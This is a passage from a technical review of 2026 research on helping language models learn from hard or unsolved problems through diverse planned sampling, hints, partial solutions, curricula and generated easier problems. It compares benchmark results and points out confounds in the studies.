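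| 64 independent samples, temperature 1.5 | 1,080 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 4 GROOT samples | 220 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| 4 VS samples | 194 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| 4 GROOT samples, incorrect only | 0 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 12.8 |

The number of correct examples can't explain the gain, because drawing 64 independent samples per problem produced several times as many as GROOT or VS did. Planning adds one call per problem, so generation takes about 1.25 times as much computation, but that can't explain the gain either, because doubling the independent samples from four to eight left pass@64 at 5.3. Doubling the GROOT or VS samples also didn't help.

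Frontier problems favour any model that differs from the starting model, because the starting model's failures define them. The full test sets are a fairer comparison:

| Training data, per problem | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.8 | 29.4 | 34.3 |
| 64 independent samples | 21.5 | 29.2 | 35.0 |
| 4 GROOT samples | 20.6 | 32.7 | 40.9 |
| 4 VS samples | 20.9 | 33.2 | 42.0 |

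GROOT and VS still improved pass@64 by about seven points but lowered pass@1 by about one. The drop in pass@1 may come mostly from the limit of 8,000 tokens per response. With a limit of 16,000, pass@1 was 22.1 for GROOT and 22.6 for VS, compared with 21.5 for four independent samples.

The gains came mainly from medium-difficulty problems. On OJBench, GROOT raised pass@64 from 18.5% to 29.3% on medium problems but only from 2.0% to 2.4% on hard ones. Planning different approaches doesn't help much if the model can't carry out any that would work.

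### What training on incorrect programs shows

The GROOT model trained only on failed programs still scored 12.8 at pass@64, while no model trained on its own independent samples scored above 9.2. Comparing all three ways of filtering the data makes the role of correctness clearer:

| Samples per problem | Correct only | All | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 independent | 5.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
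| 64 independent, temperature 1.5 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 4 GROOT | 15.5 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| 4 VS | 17.5 | 12.5 | 14.8 |

The problems are so hard that only about 3% of the GROOT and VS samples were correct, so "all" and "incorrect only" are nearly the same training set. Yet the VS scores for these two sets differ by 2.3 points, even though each score is an average over three training runs. Differences of two or three points may therefore be noise, including the one between GROOT and VS. The advantage of keeping only correct programs is also about that size, but it appeared for both methods and again with eight samples.

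An earlier calculation explains why the filter makes so little difference for independent samples. When a model trains on fresh, unfiltered samples of its own, the expected gradient is zero, and removing a handful of correct programs hardly changes the set. GROOT samples come from a different distribution because their prompts include an approach. Training on them moves the model towards how it behaves when given an approach, whether or not the program passes. A failed program can also contain a good idea with a small bug, particularly on hard problems with strict tests.

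Correctness still matters. About 220 correct GROOT programs taught the model at least as much as roughly 7,000 incorrect ones. Quality mattered more in a second experiment, in which Qwen3-4B planned about the next 200 words of a novel. The researchers scored each plan by how much it improved the model's prediction of the real text, and they kept the training sets the same size. They then measured the share of test passages for which at least one of 32 plans reduced perplexity by 10%. This share was 9.5% for the starting model, 15.4% after training on the best GROOT plans, 14.1% after training on random GROOT plans, and 11.1% after training on the worst ones.

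The results also don't prove that variety caused the gain. Every GROOT or VS example benefits from a separate planning step, and learning to plan could help even if all the plans were the same. A direct test would be to generate one approach per problem and use it for all four attempts. Gurung and colleagues judge diversity by its effects on scores such as pass@k, so they don't show that the trained models use more strategies. The rise in pass@1 on frontier problems, from 0.2 to 1.4 for GROOT, suggests that the model got better at solving them, since spreading attempts over more strategies would mainly help at larger k.

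Longer responses are another possible cause. 28% of the GROOT model's responses and 33% of the VS model's hit the 8,000-token limit, compared with 3% of the starting model's. Some of these responses may have been rambling, but longer reasoning can help on hard problems.

### Comparison with a much larger teacher

Gurung and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a model with 235 billion parameters, write the training examples. They tested the resulting 4B models with a limit of 16,000 tokens, because examples from the teacher led to longer responses:

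| Samples | Author | Pass@64 on held-out frontier problems | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 independent | 4B model itself | 5.8 | 0.2% |
| 4 independent | 235B teacher | 13.4 | 7.1% |
| 4 GROOT | 4B model itself | 20.1 | 15.4% |
| 4 GROOT | 235B teacher | 17.8 | 32.4% |
| 4 VS | 4B model itself | 22.8 | 19.2% |
| 4 VS | 235B teacher | 17.7 | 30.6% |

The small model learned more from its own planned solutions than from the teacher's independent ones. Length can't fully explain the ranking, because the models trained on the teacher's GROOT and VS samples had the most responses cut off but not the highest scores. Length may explain part of the gain, since scores in the first four rows rise with it except at the last step.

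The advantage over the teacher was much smaller on problems like those used in training. On frontier problems from Cobalt, the source of the training set, all the models except the one trained on its own independent samples scored between 39% and 40% at pass@64. The researchers report that even incorrect samples from the small model beat the teacher's independent ones. But with the shorter limit, the incorrect GROOT samples led by only 12.8 to 12.4 on the held-out benchmarks, and on Cobalt the teacher's samples did better, 36.5 to 26.4.

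The result may also depend on which models are paired. Gurung and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nemotron3-Nano-4B and a 120-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. The small model's own GROOT and VS samples again beat the teacher's independent samples, but having the teacher write the GROOT and VS samples helped too, raising VS from 20.8 to 27.4. The researchers suggest that Nemotron's teacher and student may reason more alike.

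### Does the advantage last through reinforcement learning?

The researchers then continued training with MaxRL, an algorithm like GRPO that divides each reward by the group's average reward. This table shows pass@64 on held-out frontier problems, which are different sets for the two models:

| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Nemotron, before | Nemotron, after |
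|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| 4 independent samples | 5.2 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 33.3 |
| 4 GROOT samples | 15.5 | 18.0 | 19.9 | 31.0 |
| 4 VS samples | 17.5 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 33.6 |

For Qwen, much of the advantage lasted through reinforcement learning. The GROOT model stayed well ahead, while the VS model lost a little coverage. For Nemotron, reinforcement learning removed the advantage in final scores, but the GROOT and VS models still needed fewer steps to reach 40% at pass@8 on validation problems. The VS model took 28 steps and the GROOT model took 48, compared with 64 for the model trained on independent samples and 68 for the one with no earlier training.

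The difference between the two models may reflect how much reinforcement learning could achieve without a varied warm-up. Reinforcement learning alone tripled the untrained Nemotron model's pass@64 but only doubled Qwen's. If ordinary sampling already finds enough successes to learn from, a varied warm-up mostly speeds up training. This explanation is only a guess because it is based on two models.

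### Steering rollouts during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also vary strategies during training by adding a different instruction to each rollout. But users won't supply those instructions after training, so the model has to learn to use the strategies without them.

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses very short hints that only name a technique, such as "generating functions", rather than revealing part of a solution. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini suggests two techniques for each problem. Half the time a rollout gets no hint, and otherwise it gets one of the two at random. Training applies the usual update with the hint in the prompt, and adds a loss term that makes successful responses more likely, and failed ones less likely, given the original problem alone.

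Because one hint may work better than another, the method, NudgeRL, splits each rollout's advantage into two parts:

(reward − average for this hint) + λ · (average for this hint − average for all rollouts)

Suppose three of four rollouts succeed with one hint and one of four with the other. At λ = 1, the formula reduces to GRPO's, and each success has an advantage of 0.5 before normalising. A λ below 1 favours successes with the less reliable hint. Lee and colleagues used λ = 1.1, which gives 0.525 to a success with the reliable hint and 0.475 to one with the other. The extra variety therefore comes from the sampling, and the reward slightly discourages it.

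With eight rollouts per problem, NudgeRL reached an average pass@1 of 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. GRPO scored 45.4% with eight rollouts and 48.7% with 32. NudgeRL used about a third as much computation as the 32-rollout GRPO run, but 44% more than the eight-rollout run because of its extra loss term. GRPO's score fell to 45.1% with 64 rollouts, which suggests that training was unstable or that results vary by a few points between runs. Either would make the tie with 32 rollouts less certain.

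In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) looked for strategies that the model already uses, rather than asking another model for hints. They grouped the model's solutions by their internal representations and wrote a short instruction for each group. Of seven candidate strategies, they kept the five that the model reliably used when instructed. Without instructions, the model mostly used a single strategy on any one problem. When all its first attempts failed, switching to the best alternative solved more problems than sampling more with the usual strategy or with no instruction. But they chose the best alternative in hindsight, so this result shows how much switching could help rather than what a training method would achieve.

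Their training method, Problem-Strategy Rollout Allocation (PSRA), has to choose without hindsight. It makes two attempts at each problem with each of the five strategies and two with no instruction, then makes about ten more where they are most likely to produce a mix of correct and incorrect answers. If the two attempts with a strategy include one success and one failure, that strategy needs no more. If both fail, PSRA estimates the chance that further attempts would succeed. For example, if a strategy was expected to succeed 25% of the time, two failures lower that estimate to 17%, and three more attempts have a 38% chance of including a success. If it was expected to succeed 50% of the time, that chance is 64%, so PSRA gives extra attempts to the strategy with the higher expected success rate first.

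The model trained with PSRA solved 26% of the held-out problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 16 attempts before training. The model trained with GRPO, using the same generation budget, solved 17%. A version with randomly chosen guidance solved 19%, so the choice of strategies seems to matter. Some of these successes must be luck, as with any second batch of attempts, but luck should help all three models about equally.

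*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers individual words instead. When the model reaches the end of a sentence and the next word is uncertain, a small added network, the controller, chooses a word such as "However" or "Since" and raises its probability to 0.5. Eight of the ten rollouts for each problem use the controller, which learns from the same advantages as the model. A correct mathematics rollout that uses a promoted word can also receive a bonus if its reasoning made the answer more predictable.

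The researchers trained two models with each of two algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. In all four combinations, Guided-RLVR's average score on mathematics and code was 1.1 to 2.8 points higher than that of the best alternative. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the controller was first trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, while the other methods had no such help.

It is also less clear that Guided-RLVR changes the model's strategy. The word "However" might lead the model to reconsider its approach, or just to rephrase its last sentence. With 128 samples per MATH problem, Guided-RLVR scored 0.70 for textual variety, compared with 0.60 for GRPO. But the share of a solution's equations that appeared in no other solution to the same problem was only slightly higher, at 0.16 compared with 0.13.

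## Learning from problems that the model never solves

On some problems every attempt fails, however varied the attempts are. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success 1.6% of the time, and a training run that visits the problem ten times has a 15% chance of producing one. Until a success appears, GRPO gets no signal from the problem, and UCPO and the unlikeliness reward have no correct rollouts to reweight.

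Some problems look unsolvable only because the model's responses are cut off. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) raised the response limit of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens on a set of mostly difficult problems. The share of problems that the model failed in all eight attempts fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. The remaining problems need another source of training signal, such as part of a solution, a hint, an easier problem or a finer comparison of the failed attempts.

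### Why more exploration isn't enough

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested the usual exploration methods on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Adding an entropy bonus or raising the upper clipping limit made hardly any more of them solvable than ordinary training did, and both made token entropy grow out of control. Pass@k training did worse than ordinary training, and a larger k made it worse still. Qu and colleagues explain that pass@k training narrows the gap in reward between correct and incorrect rollouts, so the model learns less from a rare success.

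In a fresh evaluation, the starting model did solve these problems in 0.57% of attempts, and GRPO on 256 of them raised that to 13.6%. But adding easy problems to the training set undid much of the progress. In the table, "guidance" means that half of the hard training prompts included the beginning of a solution. All tests were without guidance:

| Training problems | Guidance | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
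|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard | No | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard | Yes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | No | 8.2 | 23.8 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | Yes | 14.3 | 38.9 | 38.1 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | No | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | Yes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to ray interference, the tendency of training to improve performance on problems that already earn reward at the expense of those that don't. Including easy problems may also leave fewer rollouts for each hard one, but this can't fully explain the drop, since the guided runs included the same easy problems and lost little. However, including easy problems also improved scores on HMMT, a mathematics competition.

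### Revealing the beginning of a solution

POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) puts the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt and tells the model to continue from there. It uses the shortest opening that lets the starting model succeed at least once. The update uses the same prompt as the rollout, so it makes successful continuations more probable when the opening is present, but it doesn't directly train the model to solve the problem without the opening.

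Guided practice can still improve unguided attempts if both pass through similar intermediate points. Suppose an unguided attempt reaches a key step 5% of the time and finishes correctly from there 2% of the time, for an overall success rate of 0.1%. If guided practice raises the chance of finishing from that step to 60%, the overall success rate rises to 3%. A group of 16 attempts then contains at least one success 39% of the time, which is often enough for ordinary training to take over.

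Qu and colleagues argue that this works because the model often restates or rechecks the steps it was given, and so practises from points it could reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the partial solution. With this instruction, it solved more problems when given guidance but had a lower pass@32 without guidance.

Human solutions worked badly as training examples. Fine-tuning on the full solutions left pass@1 on the hard problems at 2.0% and lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48.1% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning on each opening followed by the model's own successful continuation reached 5.1% on the hard problems, well below ordinary GRPO.

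### Withdrawing the help step by step

POPE keeps each opening fixed throughout training, while Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, shorten the help as the model improves. They found that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at each of 147 problems in a set of 2,000. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on the full set, the model still failed all eight attempts at more than 75% of those 147 problems.

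A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote step-by-step solutions to these problems. With a quarter of the steps in the prompt, the small model's pass@8 rose from 2.2% to 34.0%, and with all of them it reached 85.4%. Zhu and Han kept 128 problems that the teacher had solved correctly and trained on them with a method called Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC):

1. Each problem starts with a maximum hint length equal to the full solution.
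2. At each visit, MFC picks a length at random between zero and the maximum and reveals that many steps.
3. If at least half of the rollouts succeed, that length becomes the new maximum. Failures never raise it again.

For an eight-step solution, the chance that a visit has no hint starts at one in nine and rises to one in four after the model succeeds with three steps revealed. An earlier method, AdaBack, also raises the minimum hint length after failures, so it tends to settle at a level where the model still needs help. By the end of training, about 60% of visits had no hint under MFC, compared with 40% under AdaBack.

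The next table gives average pass@1 on nine benchmarks and pass@256 on 90 AIME problems:

| Training | Problems | 1.7B, average | 1.7B, AIME pass@256 | 0.6B, average | 0.6B, AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8 | 57.8 | 22.9 | 40.0 |
| GRPO without hints | 2,000 | 44.3 | 60.0 | 31.3 | 43.9 |
| AdaBack | 128 | 45.8 | 66.7 | 32.8 | 50.9 |
| MFC | 128 | 47.3 | 70.0 | 34.0 | 53.9 |

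MFC also had the highest AIME pass@k at every k tested from 1 to 256. At k = 256, it led GRPO by ten points, a difference of nine problems, with both models. Plain GRPO did slightly better on MATH-500 and on the 200 test problems most like the training data. A simpler curriculum, which used a fixed mix of hint lengths, beat GRPO with the larger model but not with the smaller one.

Training on 128 problems instead of 2,000 reduces the number of problems needed but not the computation, because all runs had the same number of steps. Each of the 128 problems came up about 1,200 times, compared with about 77 times for each of the 2,000. The comparison also changes both the choice of problems and the teacher's help. Giving the same kind of help on problems that the model sometimes solves would show whether the unsolved ones are especially valuable.

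Fine-tuning the 1.7B model on the same 128 solutions raised its average only to 39.8, so copying the teacher's solutions doesn't explain the result. However, the fine-tuning took about 15 minutes, compared with 90 hours for reinforcement learning.

MFC's emphasis on unaided visits has a mathematical reason. Let J be the model's expected reward without hints, and let m be the share of training visits without one. For a small step of size η,

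ΔJ ≈ η [m · ∇J·∇J₀ + (1 − m) · ∇J·∇Jₕ]

where J₀ and Jₕ are the expected rewards on visits without and with a hint. The first product is normally positive, because unaided visits train the skill that J measures. The second depends on how much the two kinds of visit have in common, and it can be zero or negative.

### When hints give too much away

A hint can be a few words of advice instead of part of a solution. The 2026 paper *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a problem about the bases b in which 17 divides 97. The weakest hint suggests writing both numbers in terms of b, as b + 7 and 9b + 7. Stronger hints lead to the step 9b + 7 − 9(b + 7) = −56, after which the model only has to find the suitable divisors of 56.

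Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a successful response y depends on hint h:

reliance = log p(y | x, h) − log p(y | x)

They prove that the success rate without the hint is at least the success rate with the hint multiplied by exp(−r), where r is the average reliance over correct responses. If half of the hinted attempts succeed and r is 2 nats, at least 6.8% of unhinted attempts would succeed. At 10 nats, this lower bound drops to 0.002%.

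Their method, HiLL, trains a separate 4-billion-parameter model to write the hints. This model sees a reference solution and one of the failed attempts. It earns more reward for hints that produce a mix of successes and failures, and less for hints with high reliance. The update to the main model keeps the hint in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Source of the hint | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
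|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Scaf-GRPO | A separate teacher model | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| Self-hinting | The model itself, from a reference solution | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | A trained hint writer | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | A trained hint writer | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Without the penalty, reliance rose steadily during training. The penalty made hints shorter and more general, and improved accuracy by 0.9 and 1.5 points. But HiLL took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per step as GRPO, and the comparison doesn't include a GRPO run with the same amount of computation.

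In practice, HiLL divides reliance by response length, which greatly weakens the penalty. Suppose a hint raises the probability of one decisive token from 0.0001 to nearly 1 in a 1,000-token response. Reliance is 9.2 nats, but the average per token is only 0.009. With HiLL's settings, the hint loses 3% of its reward. The penalty can therefore discourage help spread over many tokens but barely affect a hint that supplies the one step the model lacked.

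The rule against revealing answers can fail too. One published example asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and HiLL's hint mentions "a result just above 25". A model could use that number to choose or adjust its answer without learning the geometry, and the verifier would still accept the answer.

The content of hints still matters. *H²R* (2026) gave each training problem the hints from a different problem, in the same format and quantity, and found no consistent improvement over training without hints. Giving each problem its own hints in the wrong order and without labels produced about half the full benefit.

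### Removing the hint before the update

A more direct way to teach the model to solve problems without a hint is to sample a response with the hint, then pair it with the original prompt for training. STaR's rationalization did this with the answer as the hint. But the hint changes the distribution the response is sampled from, so some of its steps may be very improbable without the hint.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, correct for this in a model that reasons about images and can write code to inspect them. When all eight rollouts fail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solves the problem and turns its solution into a hint without the answer. The model tries again with the hint, and the update then uses each token's probability ratio

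r = p(token | problem, earlier tokens) / p_old(token | problem, hint, earlier tokens)

If a crucial token has a 50% chance of being chosen with the hint but 0.1% without it, r is 0.002. In a correct rollout, the update for that token is then 1/500 as strong as for a token that the hint didn't affect. In an incorrect rollout, clipping removes the update entirely. The correction keeps training stable, but it weakens the updates most on the tokens where the hint contributed most. STaR applies no such correction, so it trains at full strength on hinted steps, including steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

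The benefit of hints was modest. Adding them to GRPO raised average accuracy on 13 benchmarks from 57.1% to 57.6%. When training also included a reward for using code only where necessary, hints raised it from 57.8% to 59.0%.

### Easier problems that teach a missing step

Training on easier problems avoids the mismatch between prompts, because the model never sees a hint. But the easier problems must teach something that the hard problem requires. Lu and colleagues first checked whether such problems exist. They took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in every attempt and got correct solutions from a pool of five frontier models. For each problem, they had a language model check that one simpler subproblem didn't give away the original solution, then put the subproblem and its solution in the prompt.

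The model then solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. Luck can explain only a small part of this improvement, because on a separate set of about 1,250 unsolved problems, eight new attempts without help succeeded at least once on 9.5%.

Their method, MagicBeanStalk, turns this idea into training data. The frontier models break a hard problem into subproblems, and the subproblems into smaller ones, keeping a breakdown only if it helps a weaker model solve the larger problem. They then write harder versions of the smallest subproblems and combine them into new problems with a similar structure. The target model trains with ordinary GRPO on only the problems that it solves in one to seven of eight attempts.

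MagicBeanStalk produced usable problems from 74.7% of the roughly 1,250 unsolved ones, compared with 43.8% when the same frontier models were asked directly for variations. After training on MagicBeanStalk's problems, gpt-oss-120b solved 25.0% of the original problems within eight attempts, compared with 23.2% after training on the direct variations. Both results are well above the 9.5% expected from resampling, but the difference between them is small.

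The two methods differed more on new problems, where the response limit turned out to matter. All the models in this table trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens:

| Training of gpt-oss-120b | Eight benchmarks, 16,000 tokens | Eight benchmarks, 32,000 tokens | 47 very hard problems, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 75.9 | 16.2 |
| Existing problems of suitable difficulty | 67.1 | 72.0 | 18.9 |
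| Direct variations | 66.4 | 75.6 | 20.6 |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6 | 77.4 | 27.1 |

With a longer output limit, MagicBeanStalk's gain on the eight benchmarks shrank from 8.3 points to 1.5, so much of the original gain came from learning to finish within the original limit. The 11-point gain on the very hard problems is better evidence of improved problem-solving, though it amounts to about five problems.

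The frontier models write the problems and supply the answers, and a model that wrote its own easier problems would have to do both. Checking answers is easier in integration, because a program can check an antiderivative by differentiating it. A model that fails on the integral of x³eˣ could practise on the integral of xeˣ without a stronger model or an answer key. In most of mathematics, the model would have to rely on something like a majority vote over its own answers. Qi and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles showed that unreliable self-judgments can limit progress.

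Choosing useful practice problems may be just as hard. MagicBeanStalk's teachers had a correct solution, yet their direct variations failed to produce a usable problem more than half the time. A model that can't solve the original problem has less information for choosing which step to practise.

### Credit for failed attempts

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, look for a signal in failed rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps and compared its failed rollouts on problems it soon solved with those on problems it didn't. On the soon-solved problems, more of the uncertainty came early in the response. They measured this with d, the average exponential of token entropy over the first 20% of the response divided by the same average over the whole response.

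The evidence that a "jump" is a real breakthrough is weaker than the term suggests. In one continuation of the training run, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved while 116 went the other way, which could happen by chance alone. Early uncertainty may therefore identify problems that the model could already solve occasionally. The signal was also weak on programming problems. Given one problem that was about to be solved and one that wasn't, it would rank them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

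Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO) uses d to grade the rollouts in a group where every attempt failed. It rescales the d values to run from 0 to 1, then negates them to get the advantages. If three failed attempts have d values of 1.4, 1.1 and 0.8, their advantages are −1, −0.5 and 0. The heaviest penalty therefore goes to the kind of attempt associated with an approaching success. This seems backwards, but the argument is that the model still has plausible alternatives at the uncertain points in such an attempt, so a penalty can redirect it, whereas a confident mistake is hard to change.

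NAPO adds almost no computation and requires no outside help. Each cell gives pass@1 / pass@256:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Math-Beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 / 73.3 | 3.1 / 40.0 | 28.5 / 100 | 4.3 / 39.8 |
| GRPO | 28.3 / 70.0 | 13.5 / 46.7 | 73.5 / 97.5 | 13.4 / 33.7 |
| NAPO | 29.9 / 80.0 | 12.2 / 53.3 | 71.4 / 97.5 | 13.5 / 35.9 |

The AIME gains over GRPO at pass@256 were three problems in one case and two in the other. On Math-Beyond, a benchmark designed to test whether training expands what a model can solve, the starting model did best. Results with Llama-3.1-8B were mixed, and pass@256 on AIME 2025 fell from 20.0% to 13.3%.

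Giving every failed rollout the same penalty worked much worse than NAPO, which suggests that varying the penalty matters. This result also conflicts with the earlier experiment, in which uniform penalties on unsolved problems raised coverage. Randomly shuffling NAPO's penalties among the failed rollouts would show whether early uncertainty is a useful way to assign them.

### Which methods count as self-improvement

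In all these methods, the model trains on text that it wrote itself. They differ in what else enters the training, beyond the original problems and their answers:

| Method | Added information | Source | Prompt in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Beginning of a solution | Humans | Same as in the rollout |
| MFC | First steps of a solution | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Same as in the rollout |
| HiLL | Hint | A small model with a reference solution | Same as in the rollout |
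| Self-hinting | Hint | The model itself with a reference solution | Same as in the rollout |
| Beacon | Hint | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original problem only |
| MagicBeanStalk | New problems and answers | Five frontier models | New problem only |
| NAPO | None | – | Original problem only |

If self-improvement means learning from nothing but problems and a verifier, only NAPO qualifies, and it has the least convincing gains on unsolved problems. STaR's rationalization comes close, since it reveals an answer that the verifier already has. Self-hinting doesn't need a stronger model, but it uses a reference solution, which contains far more information than an answer. The other methods are better described as assisted learning. They differ from distillation because the model has to work out a correct response itself.

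This difference could let a student outperform its teachers. DeepSeek v4 Flash rose from 72.4% to 77.9% on the eight benchmarks after training on MagicBeanStalk's problems. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the teachers, scored 71.6% with the same 16,000-token limit, although a higher limit might change the order. The teachers also did better as a group than individually. With one attempt each at the 98 hard problems, the best teacher solved only 59. Models of similar strength might therefore be able to write useful problems for one another, which would matter most for the strongest models because they have no stronger teacher.
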